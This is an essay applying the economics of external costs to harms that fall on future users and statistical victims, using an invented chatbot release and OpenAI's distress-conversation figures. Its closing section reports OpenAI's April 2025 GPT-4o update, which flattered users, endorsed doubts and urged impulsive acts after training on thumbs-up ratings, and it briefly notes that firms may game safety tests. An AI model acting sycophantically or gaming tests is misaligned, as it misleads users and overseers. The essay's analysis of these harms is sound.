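# Costs with no bearer at the time of the decision: harms to future users and statistical harms that pricing struggles to reach

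## External costs and the people who bear them

An external cost is a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose decision causes it. In the textbook case of factory smoke, the owner pays for coal and labour, but the neighbours pay for extra washing, damaged buildings and more artificial light. The early twentieth-century economist Pigou described the general pattern in *The Economics of Welfare*. A person A, while serving a paying customer B, harms other people, who have no practical way to enforce compensation. Because A's accounts leave out those harms, A does more of the activity than if the harms reduced A's profits. Internalising an external cost means making the decision-maker face a price equal to it.

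Some decisions put costs on people who cannot be identified at the time. They may not yet have bought the product or been born, or they may later fall ill among thousands of others whose illness has a different cause. d'Arge (1975), in *On the Economics of Transnational Environmental Externalities*, used one definition for such cases and everyday ones, from a neighbour's noisy stereo to economic development that closes off choices for future generations. Someone disturbed by the stereo can complain, unlike future generations, but d'Arge held that in both cases the decision-maker gives too little weight to what the affected party wants.

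### A confectioner and a doctor

The 1879 English case Sturges v. Bridgman shows the usual remedies for an external cost. A confectioner in Wigmore Street used two mortars and pestles, one of which had stood in the same position for more than sixty years. A doctor moved into neighbouring premises in Wimpole Street, and eight years later he built a consulting room at the bottom of the garden, next to the confectioner's kitchen. The noise and vibration then kept him from listening to his patients' chests. He sued, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop.

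Suppose (the figures are invented) that the machinery earns the confectioner £100 a year and costs the doctor £150 a year in lost work. If the law lets the confectioner carry on, the doctor can offer him £125 to stop, and both come out ahead. If the doctor has the legal right to stop him, the confectioner would have to offer more than £150 to keep the machinery running, which is more than it earns him, so the machinery stops either way. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, concluded that when bargaining costs nothing, the court's ruling determines who pays whom but does not affect how the parties use their resources. Economists now use the term Coasean bargaining for cases where the person who causes an external cost and the person who bears it agree privately on how much of it there will be.

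Two other remedies lead to the same comparison. A court could make the confectioner pay the doctor £150 a year in damages, or the government could levy a corrective (Pigouvian) tax, set equal to the external cost of the act. The machinery earns the confectioner only £100, so he would stop using it under either charge. If it earned him £200, he would pay and carry on. Internalising a cost therefore stops an act only when it is worth less to the causer than it costs the bearer. The tax has this effect even if the doctor never receives the money.

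Coase opposed using a tax as the default remedy. He thought of harm as reciprocal, since protecting the doctor hurts the confectioner, and the confectioner's machinery would have disturbed no one if the doctor had built his room elsewhere. A thicker wall might have been the cheapest solution, but a tax on the confectioner alone gives the doctor no reason to build one.

A cost's choice time is the moment of the decision that causes it. In this case, that was when the confectioner installed his older mortar. The doctor was not yet his neighbour and may not have been born, so there was nobody to bargain with. A remedy was still possible later because the noise was continuing and the confectioner could stop it. The judges considered a similar sequence, in which a forge stands on a barren moor that later fills with houses. If the mortar had done all its damage irreversibly before the doctor arrived,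 an order to stop would not have helped him, and compensation would have been the only possible remedy.

### What a bearer supplies

The bearer of a cost is the person it falls on, who could in principle value it, refuse it or claim compensation for it. The decider can learn how large the cost is from the bearer's valuation. By consenting or refusing, the bearer settles beforehand whether the decider may impose it. A claim afterwards moves the loss back to the decider, and the prospect of that claim gives the decider a reason to be careful.

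Legal rules differ in how much control they leave to the person who bears a cost. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) distinguished three ways of protecting an entitlement, such as an entitlement to quiet. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts, so the holder both sets its value and can veto the sale. Under a liability rule, the taker may go ahead without the holder's consent and pay a value set by the state. The holder has a claim only to that amount, even if he would have asked for more. If an entitlement is inalienable, the law forbids its sale even when holder and buyer both want it, so the holder can refuse but his consent has no effect.

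Accidents show why the law cannot always require consent. Under a property rule, a driver would have to negotiate before every trip with each person he might run over, and buy from each of them the right to knock off an arm or a leg. Calabresi and Melamed judged such negotiations extremely expensive, often prohibitively so. Accident law therefore lets the driver decide without them, and the injured come forward afterward. It is common for the bearer to be absent when a decision is made, and this does not by itself show that no correction will work. Much depends on whether the bearer ever comes forward, and with what evidence.

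### Four kinds of absence

Some people who will bear a cost are alive when the decision is made but do not yet use the product, or nobody can yet identify them. d'Arge's example is an airport that draws people to live around it, whom the noise then disturbs. Two terms cover most such cases. A future user is someone, born or unborn, who will use a product but does not use it when the decision is made. A statistical victim is someone whom a known risk can be expected to harm but whom no one can identify in advance. The cost has an identifiable bearer once someone moves in, signs up or gets hurt.

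Other people who bear a cost do not yet exist when the decision is made. A town that buries long-lived waste under empty land imposes a risk on people who will live there in two hundred years. Once born, those people can put a value on the harm and perhaps sue whoever is still responsible for the waste, but they will never have had the chance to refuse the burial. In some cases, there is a more basic problem that is also permanent. A large decision can change who meets whom and therefore who is born, and then the people it seems to harm would never have lived otherwise. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

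A harm can also be diffuse, which means it is spread so thinly, or so mixed with other causes, that no one affected can ever show their share of it. This is true even of people who are already customers when the decision is made. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of people losing trust in online sources as the use of AI systems grows, a harm for which it may be difficult to hold any one company strictly liable.

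Finally, a harm can leave no one able to claim compensation or to pay it. For example, a dam may burst, drown the families living below it, and bankrupt both its owner and the insurer. The families lived there before the dam was built and could have said then what the risk was worth to them and whether they accepted it, but the disaster permanently destroys their claim. A risk is uninsurable when the harm would be too large for any court award or insurance policy to cover.

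| The bearer | Can value or refuse the risk at choice time | Can claim afterwards | How long the absence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| is not yet a user, or not yet identifiable | Present users can, for their own small risk; future users cannot | Yes, after appearing and discovering the harm | Until the person appears |
| is not yet born | No | Possibly, after birth | Partly until birth, partly for ever |
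| can never show a share of the harm | Yes, as one of a group | No | Permanent |
| is dead, or faces a causer who cannot pay | Yes | No | Permanent |

The same person can move from one row to another. For example, a future user who gets hurt becomes identifiable, but may then find that nobody can tell what caused the injury.

### The running example: an invented chatbot release

All figures in this example are invented. A firm is deciding whether to release a new version of a chatbot, and the release would gain it $300 million. Over three years, 100 million people would use the new version, of whom 40 million are users today and 60 million are future users. Regardless of the release, each of them has a 1 in 2,000 chance of suffering a certain serious injury during those three years. The release adds 1 in 200,000 to that chance, and each injury counts as a cost of $1 million. For simplicity,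 the example leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay, assumes that this price does not reflect the added risk, and treats a dollar in year three as equal to a dollar today.

| | Present users | Future users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 million | 60 million | 100 million |
| Expected background injuries | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected extra injuries | 200 | 300 | 500 |
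| Cost of the extra injuries | $200 million | $300 million | $500 million |

If only present users count, the release costs $200 million and gains $300 million, so it appears to be worth $100 million. Counting everyone raises the cost to $500 million, which leaves a net loss of $200 million. The additional $300 million in costs falls on people who have no account with the firm when it decides.

The example also contains diffuse harm. By the end of the three years about 50,500 users have the injury, and the release caused 500 of those cases, or roughly 1 in 101. No injured user can show that their case is one of the 500, whether they used the chatbot from the first day or joined in the third year. The total excess is also hard to detect. If the injuries occur independently, a count of 50,000 has a standard deviation of about 224, its square root. An excess of 500 is a little over twice that,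 and an analyst could recognise it only by knowing the background rate very precisely.

### The claim that a price has nothing to attach to

A common claim is that a price or a bearer-based correction cannot apply where a cost has no bearer. Writers on climate and on AI have stated parts of this claim. *The Value and Applicability of Coasian Bargaining in an Intergenerational Setting* (2011) says, "The future cannot sit opposite the present at any negotiating table," but also considers whether a living party could represent the future's interests. On AI, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points to future generations who can neither penalise companies nor prevent the harm, and predicts that companies will invest too little in preventing it.

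The claim combines two propositions. The first, that bargaining, consent, liability and insurance fail without a bearer, is plausible on its face because each needs a person to sign, refuse or sue, although a bearer who appears later may be enough for some of them. The second, that any price fails, is much more doubtful, because a tax can be charged on the act itself, whether or not anyone yet bears the cost. Pigou saw that a new contract between two parties cannot cure a harm to outsiders, and he concluded that the State could intervene with taxes, as it already did on alcohol and petrol. His "crowning illustration" of a cost missing from private accounts was factory work by women just before and after giving birth, which he believed gravely injured their children's health. Those children could not have bargained with anyone. Calabresi and Melamed likewise imagined an excise tax on selling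 land to polluters, equal to the state's estimate of the loss to neighbours too numerous to bargain for themselves.

Faivre and Cen (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a tax can make firms bear the cost of the social harms they cause, and they note that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A meter reading is enough to levy such a tax. They also warn that many other AI harms are difficult to measure, and that privacy loss and discrimination may be poor candidates for taxation.

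In the running example, a corrective tax would be $5 per user, which is the $1 million valuation multiplied by the added risk of 1 in 200,000. The firm would owe $500 million, more than its $300 million gain, so it would drop the release. The tax doesn't require the people who bear the harm to consent or sue, but someone still has to value the harm and estimate the risk. A regulator who believed the added risk was 1 in 400,000 would charge $2.50 per user, the firm would owe $250 million, and the release would go ahead. The tax stops the release only if the estimated risk is above about 1 in 333,000, and the injury counts that might reveal the true risk arrive after the release, if they reveal it at all.

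A tax also needs a government willing to impose it, and only living people vote. Jaeger (2023), in *Climate change and the problem of social cost*, acknowledges the well-known obstacles between countries but attributes the intractability of climate policy to the relation between generations, because the benefits of cutting emissions arrive long after people have borne the costs. If that is right, a tax is harder to enact when the people who would bear the harm are not yet alive, even though it works without them once it is in force.

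Some writers would not price grave harms at all. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes scoring deployed language-model systems by the value they deliver minus the expected cost of their failures, but it counts only failures with a defensible money value. Its examples are a refund issued in error, wasted staff time and a contractual penalty, all of which would ordinarily appear in the operator's own accounts. For severe clinical errors and leaks of sensitive personal data, which are left out of the sum, the operator must instead keep the probability of each below a fixed limit. A limit of 1 in a million per user would rule out the chatbot release without anyone putting a dollar figure on an injury. Someone must still choose the limit, which *RADE* takes as given for each deployment.

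## What bargaining, liability and taxes need from the person harmed

Bargaining, contract, liability, insurance and taxes differ a great deal in when they need a cost to have a bearer. Some costs have no bearer when the decision is made. The claim that nothing can correct them assumes that every correction works through a bearer, who values the cost, consents to it or claims compensation for it. But the claim follows only if every correction needs that bearer at the time of the decision rather than later.

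### Bargaining and contract

Bargaining requires the person harmed to be present earliest, because the parties have to agree on the amount of harm before it happens. In the chatbot example, the 40 million present users expect $200 million of harm from the release, so they would pay at most $200 million to prevent it. The firm would want at least $300 million to cancel, so they make no deal and the release goes ahead. If the law instead lets the present users veto the release, the firm can offer them $250 million to allow it, which is more than the harm they expect and less than the firm stands to gain. As Coase predicted, the legal right affects who pays but not whether the release goes ahead. The release is the wrong outcome because the $300 million of harm to future users brings the total harm to $500 million, and moving the right between the firm and its present users does not change that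 outcome.

Even this version makes bargaining look easier than it would be. The 40 million present users would have to find one another, agree on an offer and collect the money, though each has only $5 at stake and would be better off letting the others pay.

For a contract to work, the bearer has to be there only at sign-up, which may be long after the release but is still before the new user faces any risk. Suppose every user knew of the added risk and insisted on $5 off the price. When deciding on the release, the firm would expect to lose $300 million from future users and $200 million from present ones, and would drop it. The future users would not have to be there for the decision, as long as the firm could predict how they would react. The example rules this out by assuming that the price does not reflect the added risk, which is plausible for a risk of 1 in 200,000 that no user could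 notice. The contract therefore fails because users, present users included, don't know about the risk. A contract also does nothing for people who will never sign one, such as those who will live above the buried waste in two hundred years.

### Liability and insurance

When the decision is made, liability only requires that the decision-maker expect to pay later. If each of the 500 people injured by the release could prove the cause and collect $1 million, the firm would expect to pay $500 million and would cancel the release. Since the release is worth $300 million to the firm, more than 300 of the 500 would have to win their cases for liability to deter it. In the example, the injured people do bring claims, but none can win under a rule that requires each claimant to prove that the release caused their own injury.

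An insurer can price a liability policy without knowing in advance who will be hurt, as long as it can estimate the number and size of claims. But the policy covers only what the firm must pay, which can be far less than the harm it causes. If no injured user can win in court, the premium for this risk will be close to zero, and the policy will give the firm no added reason for caution.

Users could instead insure themselves. Leaving out the insurer's own costs, a policy that paid $1 million for the injury, whatever its cause, would cost $500 per person for the background risk over three years. The release would raise that to $505. Everyone injured would receive the money without having to prove anything about the chatbot. But the firm would bear none of the cost unless the insurer noticed the extra risk and charged chatbot users more, which drove some of them away.

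A corrective tax can deter harm without compensating anyone. The $5 charge per user stops the release even if injured users would receive none of the money.

| Correction | Needed at choice time | Needed only later | Result in the chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The bearers, or someone who can act for them | Enforcement of the deal | Release goes ahead; present users would give up at most $200 million |
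| Contract | A firm that foresees what users will accept | Users who know the risk when they sign up | Release goes ahead, because users do not know the risk |
| Liability | A firm that expects successful claims | Claimants with proof, and a firm that can pay | Release goes ahead, because no claimant has proof |
| Liability insurance | An estimate of future awards | The same as for liability | Release goes ahead, because the premium is close to zero |
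| Corrective tax | An estimate of the harm, and a government committed to charging for it | A count of users | Release stops, because the firm would owe $500 million |

Of these, only bargaining strictly requires the person harmed, or someone acting for them, to be present when the decision is made. Contract and liability require someone who can act later, and in this example they fail because people lack the information and proof they need. The general claim that all of these methods need the person harmed to be present at the decision is therefore too broad. However, a firm that expects no informed customers and no successful claimants will behave much as if the people harmed did not exist.

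### Why the money need not reach the people harmed

The tax works without its victims for a reason that goes beyond this example. Economists call a situation efficient when no feasible change would give at least one person an outcome they prefer without giving anyone an outcome they like less. The standard theory of external costs has four main lessons:

1. Except in unusual circumstances, an economy with an external cost is inefficient, so some change could benefit at least one person at nobody's expense.
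2. Some feasible alternative removes the inefficiency completely and still requires no sacrifice from anyone.
3. Making the causers pay a price equal to the external cost removes the inefficiency, provided the market has no other defect. This is true even if the money never reaches the people harmed.
4. Such a price usually leaves the people who pay it worse off than before, but transfers to them can make up their loss, so that everyone does at least as well as at the start.

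Where the money goes makes no difference to efficiency because the price works by changing what the payer does. The chatbot firm would face the same bill if the treasury spent the money on roads.

Compensating anyone who loses from the tax is a separate step. In the example, the tax costs the firm a $300 million gain and spares 100 million users an expected harm of $5 each. A government that wanted nobody to lose could pay the firm $300 million and charge each user $3, which would leave every user $2 better off in expectation. Sixty million of those users have not signed up yet, so the government would borrow their $180 million share and collect it as they did.

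Many people would object to paying a firm for not injuring its customers. The theory doesn't address that objection because it deals only with efficiency. *How the Invisible Hand is Supposed to Adjust the Natural Thermostat* explains that, in the Coasean view of climate policy, efficiency requires clear rights over the atmosphere, no matter who holds them, while ethics and politics must deal with justice. It cites a warning from the economists Dasgupta and Heal that an efficient allocation can be "perfectly 'ghastly'" if it strips later generations of raw materials.

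Applied to greenhouse gases, the lessons imply that the present generation could correct the inefficiency without any sacrifice, which surprises many people. People now alive will leave their successors polluted air, but also roads, machines and resources still in the ground. They could invest less in conventional capital and more in windmills and insulation, consume as much as before, and leave a mixture that their successors would prefer. All four lessons assume that the same people will exist whatever anyone decides, which is false for a policy as large as this one.

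### The forester's chain of buyers

A price equal to the external cost has to reflect what the absent people would pay to avoid it. Ordinary markets sometimes carry this kind of information between people who never meet. Suppose a forester is choosing between planting oaks and redwoods, neither of which anyone will fell for centuries. She plans to sell the forest before she dies, so she cares what a buyer will pay for each kind of growing tree. The buyer will care about the price at the next sale, and so on down to the owner who fells the trees and sells the timber. If each owner expects later buyers to want oak, the forester has a reason to plant oak, even though the people who will use it are not yet born.

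This chain is weak because the forester can't learn what future users will want. The forester has to guess what the next owner will guess about the owner after that. If the timber's eventual users turn out to want redwood and the forester planted something else, the planting will have matched their expected preferences but not their actual ones. A different choice of trees might then have pleased them more without making anyone else worse off.

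The chain also depends on somebody owning the thing at stake. If people expect buried waste to make the land above it dangerous in two hundred years, the land may lose value today. Its present owner then bears part of the cost of a harm to people not yet born, and can bargain or sue now. Nobody owns the safety of future chatbot users in this way. The nearest equivalent is the firm's share price, which would fall if investors expected the injuries to lead to lawsuits or lost customers, but in the example they have little reason to expect either.

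### Bargaining with someone who arrives later

Economists have also tried to show that bargaining can work when the person harmed arrives late. The easier case is when the causer can still change the amount of harm at that point. Pitchford and Snyder (2007), in *The Identity of the Generator in the Problem of Social Cost*, modelled an investor who has to build before knowing who the neighbour will be. When the neighbour arrives, the two bargain without friction and choose the level of harm that is best for them jointly, given what the investor has already built. But the investor may have built the wrong thing in order to bargain from a stronger position.

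Their example is an airport whose noise disturbs a nearby homeowner. Suppose the airport comes first and has the legal right to make as much noise as it likes. A longer runway, or one closer to the house, lets it threaten more noise if the talks fail. In the model, the airport ends up with

(1 − α)t₁ + αs − αt₂

Here, s is the most that the airport and the homeowner can achieve together, t₁ and t₂ are what each would have if the talks failed, and α is the airport's share of the gains from agreement. The minus sign before t₂ means that the airport gains by reducing what the homeowner would have without an agreement.

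In an invented example, α is one half. With a short runway, s is 180, t₁ is 100 and t₂ is 60, so the airport gets 110. A long runway reduces s to 170, t₁ to 95 and t₂ to 20, so the airport gets 122.5. It builds the long runway even though the two parties together lose 10. Pitchford and Snyder give the real case of Charles Crocker, a millionaire who wanted to buy Nicholas Yung's house in San Francisco in the 1870s. When Yung refused to sell, Crocker built a 40-foot wall around three sides of the house. Yung never gave in, but his heirs sold.

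Pitchford and Snyder found that a weaker right can sometimes reduce this waste. This right would let the airport collect damages for quietening down but not set the noise level itself. A homeowner who came first would not need the weaker right. His strongest threat is to demand silence, which costs the airport the same whatever house he builds, so he gains nothing by building differently.

In the basic model, the investor knows what the newcomer will want but not who the newcomer will be. Pitchford and Snyder note that a similar problem arises when a harm will strike one of many current neighbours and nobody knows which one. Statistical victims are in this position. For the chatbot, their approach fits risks that the firm can still reduce after new users join. A large customer who signs up in the second year could bargain with the firm over the safety settings for the third, but neither could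 undo injuries that had already happened.

### A living party who bargains for the future

People born after a harm has become irreversible cannot bargain over it, even late. In *The Value and Applicability of Bargaining in an Intergenerational Setting*, Howard (2011) remarked that the future cannot sit at the negotiating table and proposed that a living party, such as the government or an organisation like the Sierra Club, sit there instead. He compared this role to that of the representatives courts appoint for children in custody and neglect cases.

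Howard tested the idea in a model with two periods and one representative person in each. The person in the first period divides a fixed amount of labour between extracting a resource and making goods from it. Each unit of the resource adds one unit of pollution, which harms only the second period. The first person can also spend some output on research, which benefits only the second period. Output is

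Y = T × M^β × R^(1 − β)

where T is productivity, M is labour in manufacturing, R is labour in extraction, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If the first person considers only their own consumption, they spend nothing on research and put a share 1 − β of their labour into extraction. That share is the same whether the pollution does slight or terrible damage.

Howard compared this selfish outcome with three others: a benevolent planner's choice, bargaining through a government intermediary, and a tax on the harm combined with a subsidy for research. The planner's choice did best. Bargaining did much better than the selfish outcome and only marginally worse than the tax and subsidy. When research became more effective, the tax and subsidy led to more of it, while bargaining led to less.

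Howard included research partly so that the two sides could trade something other than money. He conceded that if they bargained only over pollution, the payment would be purely monetary and the arrangement would be much like a tax. He also acknowledged that "Coasian bargaining" is a misnomer when the government does the bargaining.

These results are little help in judging whether a representative could learn what future people want, because everyone in the model has the same preferences. Howard replies that a tax has the same problem, since a government cannot set the right rate for a future harm without estimating the preferences of people not yet born. On motives, he argues that politicians who care only about the people who can re-elect them will bargain weakly for the future, but will also set carbon taxes too low. These are reasonable replies to someone who prefers taxes to bargaining,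 but in making them he concedes that appointing a representative solves neither problem.

Future users also cannot help pay for a bargain made today. Someone bargaining for all 100 million chatbot users would value the harm at $500 million. If the firm has the right to release, this representative must raise at least $300 million now to stop it, without contributions from the 60 million people who are not yet users. If the users have the right to refuse, the representative can turn down any offer below $500 million, and the release stops without anyone paying. When one side cannot pay, the initial legal right determines what happens as well as who pays.

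### Whether the living would vote for the price

Jaeger applied this point to carbon in the journal *PLOS Climate*. The law in effect lets anyone pollute the atmosphere, and future generations cannot pay today's voters to stop, so any cut in emissions depends on those voters wanting it for their own reasons. He concluded that because the benefits come so late, climate policy leaves the median-aged voter, and most adults, worse off over their remaining lives. If majorities reject policies that make them worse off, national policies fail, and so do international agreements.

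Estimates from RICE-2010, a model of the climate and regional economies, show how late the benefits come. Jaeger reported a worldwide net gain from cooperation of about $500 billion in present value if the count stops about a decade after 2100, and $1 trillion if it continues through the 2120s. Actual carbon prices are consistent with his pessimism. He cited an estimate that the world average was about $2 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2019, while his middle range of recommended prices was $40 to $60.

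The argument seems to prove less than Jaeger claimed, partly because the losses differ among people now alive. *Economic disparity among generations under the Paris Agreement* reports that, worldwide, people born after 1990 gain a good deal over their lifetimes from cutting emissions, while those born before 1960 hardly gain at all. The results also depend on how the damage from warming is estimated. In most Western European countries in 2020, no age group gained under a short-term estimate, but younger groups did under a long-term one. The median voter's interests may change as these young people become a larger share of the electorate, although emissions will have continued in the meantime.

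Another objection is that people care about what happens after they die. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that older adults want their grandchildren to live well and their traditions and projects to continue, so a lower risk of collapse benefits them even if they would have died before it happened. This weakens Jaeger's assumption of self-interest but does not show how much such people would pay. The low carbon prices suggest that concern for descendants has not yet brought charges close to the recommended level, though other obstacles also hold prices down, including the temptation to let other countries cut emissions instead.

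Future generations can compensate the present one indirectly because people's lives overlap, though Jaeger also treated such payments as impossible. A young person can give up goods for someone old today, and a still younger person can repay them later. Repeated often enough, these transfers let people compensate earlier generations they never met. Public debt is a practical way to do this. A government could borrow to cut other taxes now, making up for a carbon price, and leave later taxpayers, who will enjoy the better climate, to service the debt. The arrangement depends on each generation honouring promises made before it could vote. Jaeger's own evidence on political stability is discouraging, since between 1990 and 2015 the median country had gone only about 12 years without a significant shift towards or away from democracy.

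Some governments have put a price on carbon. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Jaeger counted 61 carbon-pricing schemes worldwide as of 2020, half of them charging less than $10 per ton. This record fits a moderate version of his argument, in which the absence of future voters makes the price too low but does not stop governments from setting one.

Jaeger's own solution is to change the legal starting point by having courts find that existing constitutions already contain a right to a stable climate. He expected voters to resist adding such a right as much as they resist a carbon tax. Nealon (2023), in *Court action necessary to establish climate stability as protected right*, quotes him as saying that this would give future generations "a voice, if not a vote". Judges would then supply the motive voters lack for cutting emissions, but someone would still have to decide how large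 the cuts should be.

### Taxing AI when its harms are hard to price

The same two requirements, a number and a motive, appear throughout Faivre and Cen's 2026 survey of possible AI taxes. Some of the costs they list have an obvious measure, such as the electricity a data centre uses. They call others "diffuse and thus difficult to price". When AI systems produce false information, for example, people lose money by acting on it and time by checking material that may turn out to be true. These losses are hard to trace to a particular output or company. The expected cost of a catastrophe is even harder to estimate, because it depends on speculation about what future systems will be able to do.

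Faivre and Cen compare several taxes that a government could administer, but do not say which one lawmakers should choose. A government could tax the electricity and water that data centres use, which utilities already meter. It could tax purchases of computing time, though a firm could avoid this by building its own data centre. It could also tax each use of an AI service, perhaps by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, but this would miss most of the work of training a model. Taxes on electricity and computing would give firms a reason to move to places with lower rates.

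For harms that nobody can trace to a particular use, including misinformation and catastrophic risks, Faivre and Cen suggest a tax on unusually high profits. The tax would take money from the firms that gain most from very large models, but it would not put a price on any particular harm. In the chatbot example, a 50 percent tax on the firm's $300 million gain would leave the firm with $150 million, so it would still go ahead with the release. Any tax that takes less than the whole gain would have the same result.

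A tax on the wrong activity could fail in a different way. Suppose the government charged the firm $5 per chatbot user, whichever version the firm offered, and the number of users stayed the same. The firm would owe $500 million whether or not it released the new version, and releasing it would still add $300 million. Faivre and Cen say that a corrective tax should fall on something the payer can still reduce. They consider lower taxes for systems that pass public tests of safety or fairness, which would tie the tax more closely to the harm. But they warn that firms might learn to pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk.

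A tax on profits may still help people it does not directly protect. Faivre and Cen propose spending some of the revenue on auditing, incident reporting and other oversight. In the chatbot example, that money could pay for better records of how often the injury occurs without the new version. A regulator would need those records to detect the extra cases.

Revenue also gives a government a reason to act even if it isn't concerned about future people. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass major tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while many other laws need enough votes to overcome a filibuster. But AI firms have money and expertise for lobbying, and the people who would benefit from a tax are scattered. A government that mainly wants revenue also has little reason to set the rate equal to the harm. It may prefer a low rate that lets the activity continue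 to a high rate that ends it.

The claim about missing bearers therefore holds only in a narrower form: even a tax on the act requires someone to estimate the harm, and a living person or institution with a reason to charge for it. Both requirements are easier to meet when the harm comes soon after the use. A regulator who knew only the risk to present chatbot users could still arrive at a charge of $5 per person, and applying it to everyone who signed up would cover future users as they came. A carbon tax is harder to set because much of the harm from a ton emitted today will fall on people not yet born, and a rate based only on the harm to the living would omit their share.

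## Future users and population-wide harms in AI deployment

### A trial with 100,000 users

The chatbot firm could test its new version on some of its present users before releasing it. Suppose 100,000 people use it for the full three years. At the background rate of 1 in 2,000, about 50 of them would suffer the injury anyway. The new version adds a risk of 1 in 200,000, so the firm should expect 0.5 extra injuries. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 7 in either direction (the square root of 50). A count of 47 or 55 would be unremarkable with or without the extra risk, so the firm could not detect that risk from the trial.

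The trial can still rule out a large harm. If the new version doubled the risk, the firm would see about 100 injuries and would almost certainly notice the difference. Suppose the firm knows the background rate exactly and notices any count at least two standard deviations above it. The smallest increase it would notice is then about 14 injuries, or 28 percent. But the release stops being worthwhile once the added risk exceeds 1 in 333,000, an increase of only 0.6 percent. An increase between 0.6 and 28 percent would make the release a mistake, and the firm would probably not detect it in the trial. If the increase were close to 28 percent, the full release would injure about 14,000 extra people.

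A bigger trial doesn't solve the problem. The expected excess reaches two standard deviations only with 80 million participants, and only if the firm already knows the background rate. If the firm has to compare participants with a second group that keeps the old version, chance affects both counts, and each group needs about 160 million people. That is more than will ever use the product, and the firm would still miss the effect about half the time. A firm also wouldn't normally wait three years for results. In one month, 100,000 users would have between one and two background injuries and about 0.014 extra ones.

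The example also assumes that everyone faces the same risk. Real future users may be younger or more fragile than the people in the trial, or may use the product for something the firm never expected.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

Warning signs are much more common than injuries, so a firm can count them sooner. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for three kinds of sign, but only as percentages. The counts below are calculated from those percentages and ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, about 800 million.

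| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Count at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The counts overlap because some users show more than one sign. OpenAI wrote guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts, and used a detection system to estimate how often the signs appear in real use.

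OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimates. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a population of 10 million, a test that detected 99 percent of the 1,000 people with the disease and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else would correctly flag 990 people and wrongly flag about 10,000. The system can also miss users whose messages reveal little. OpenAI added that later figures might not be comparable with these, since its definitions and methods would change.

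Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. The 560,000 people might include some who were ill before they used it, some whose delusions it reinforced, and some whom it persuaded to see a doctor. To measure its effect, a researcher would need to know how the same people would have fared without it. The 0.07 percent figure is compatible with ChatGPT having made 1 in 100 of them worse (5,600 people), 2 in 100 better (11,200 people), or both.

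OpenAI also reported that its latest update reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80 percent across these areas. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable responses, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Better responses probably mean less harm, but these tests measured the model's responses, not what happened to users afterwards.

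A database of mental health incidents related to chatbots, which Faivre and Cen suggest as one use of tax revenue, would help investigators spot patterns. But it would leave the same gap unless it also covered similar people who don't use chatbots.

The people counted in OpenAI's figures are current users with accounts, so the company could in principle ask any of them about the risk. But those the product will make worse are still statistical victims.

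### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and the second describes the release decision in unusual detail.

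According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models partly by scoring their responses and adjusting the models to produce more high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It came to believe that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

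Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users while others kept the old one, those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. The release process had no test for sycophancy and did not yet include OpenAI's research on emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI chose to follow its users' ratings despite its testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

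A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when they read it. A person who is told that a bad plan is brilliant may well click it before the plan fails. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people at risk included present users, and OpenAI had in effect asked some of them for their opinion, but they could not weigh a harm they hadn't noticed. Average ratings also detect rare harms poorly. In a test with 100,000 users, one person's disaster would move the approval rate by a thousandth of a percentage point.

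OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. After watching early use over the weekend, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people the update harmed. If the update had carried the invented risk from the chatbot example, spread evenly over three years, and had reached all 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, it would have caused about nine extra injuries in four days. Nobody would have detected them among the some 900 injuries that would have happened anyway, because that number varies randomly by about 30. Over three years the update would have caused 2,500 extra injuries, so withdrawing it early would have prevented almost all of them, but nobody would have known which people had been spared.

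Many of those spared would have been future users. The number of weekly users rose from 500 million in April to about 800 million by October, so at least 300 million of October's weekly users had not been using it weekly in April. They had no ratings to give when OpenAI made its decision.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. It also promised to stop launches over problems such as deception and personality, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests looked good. This lowers the proof the company needs to hold back a release, which is sensible when no feasible trial could provide more.

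### Experiments on dependence and flattery

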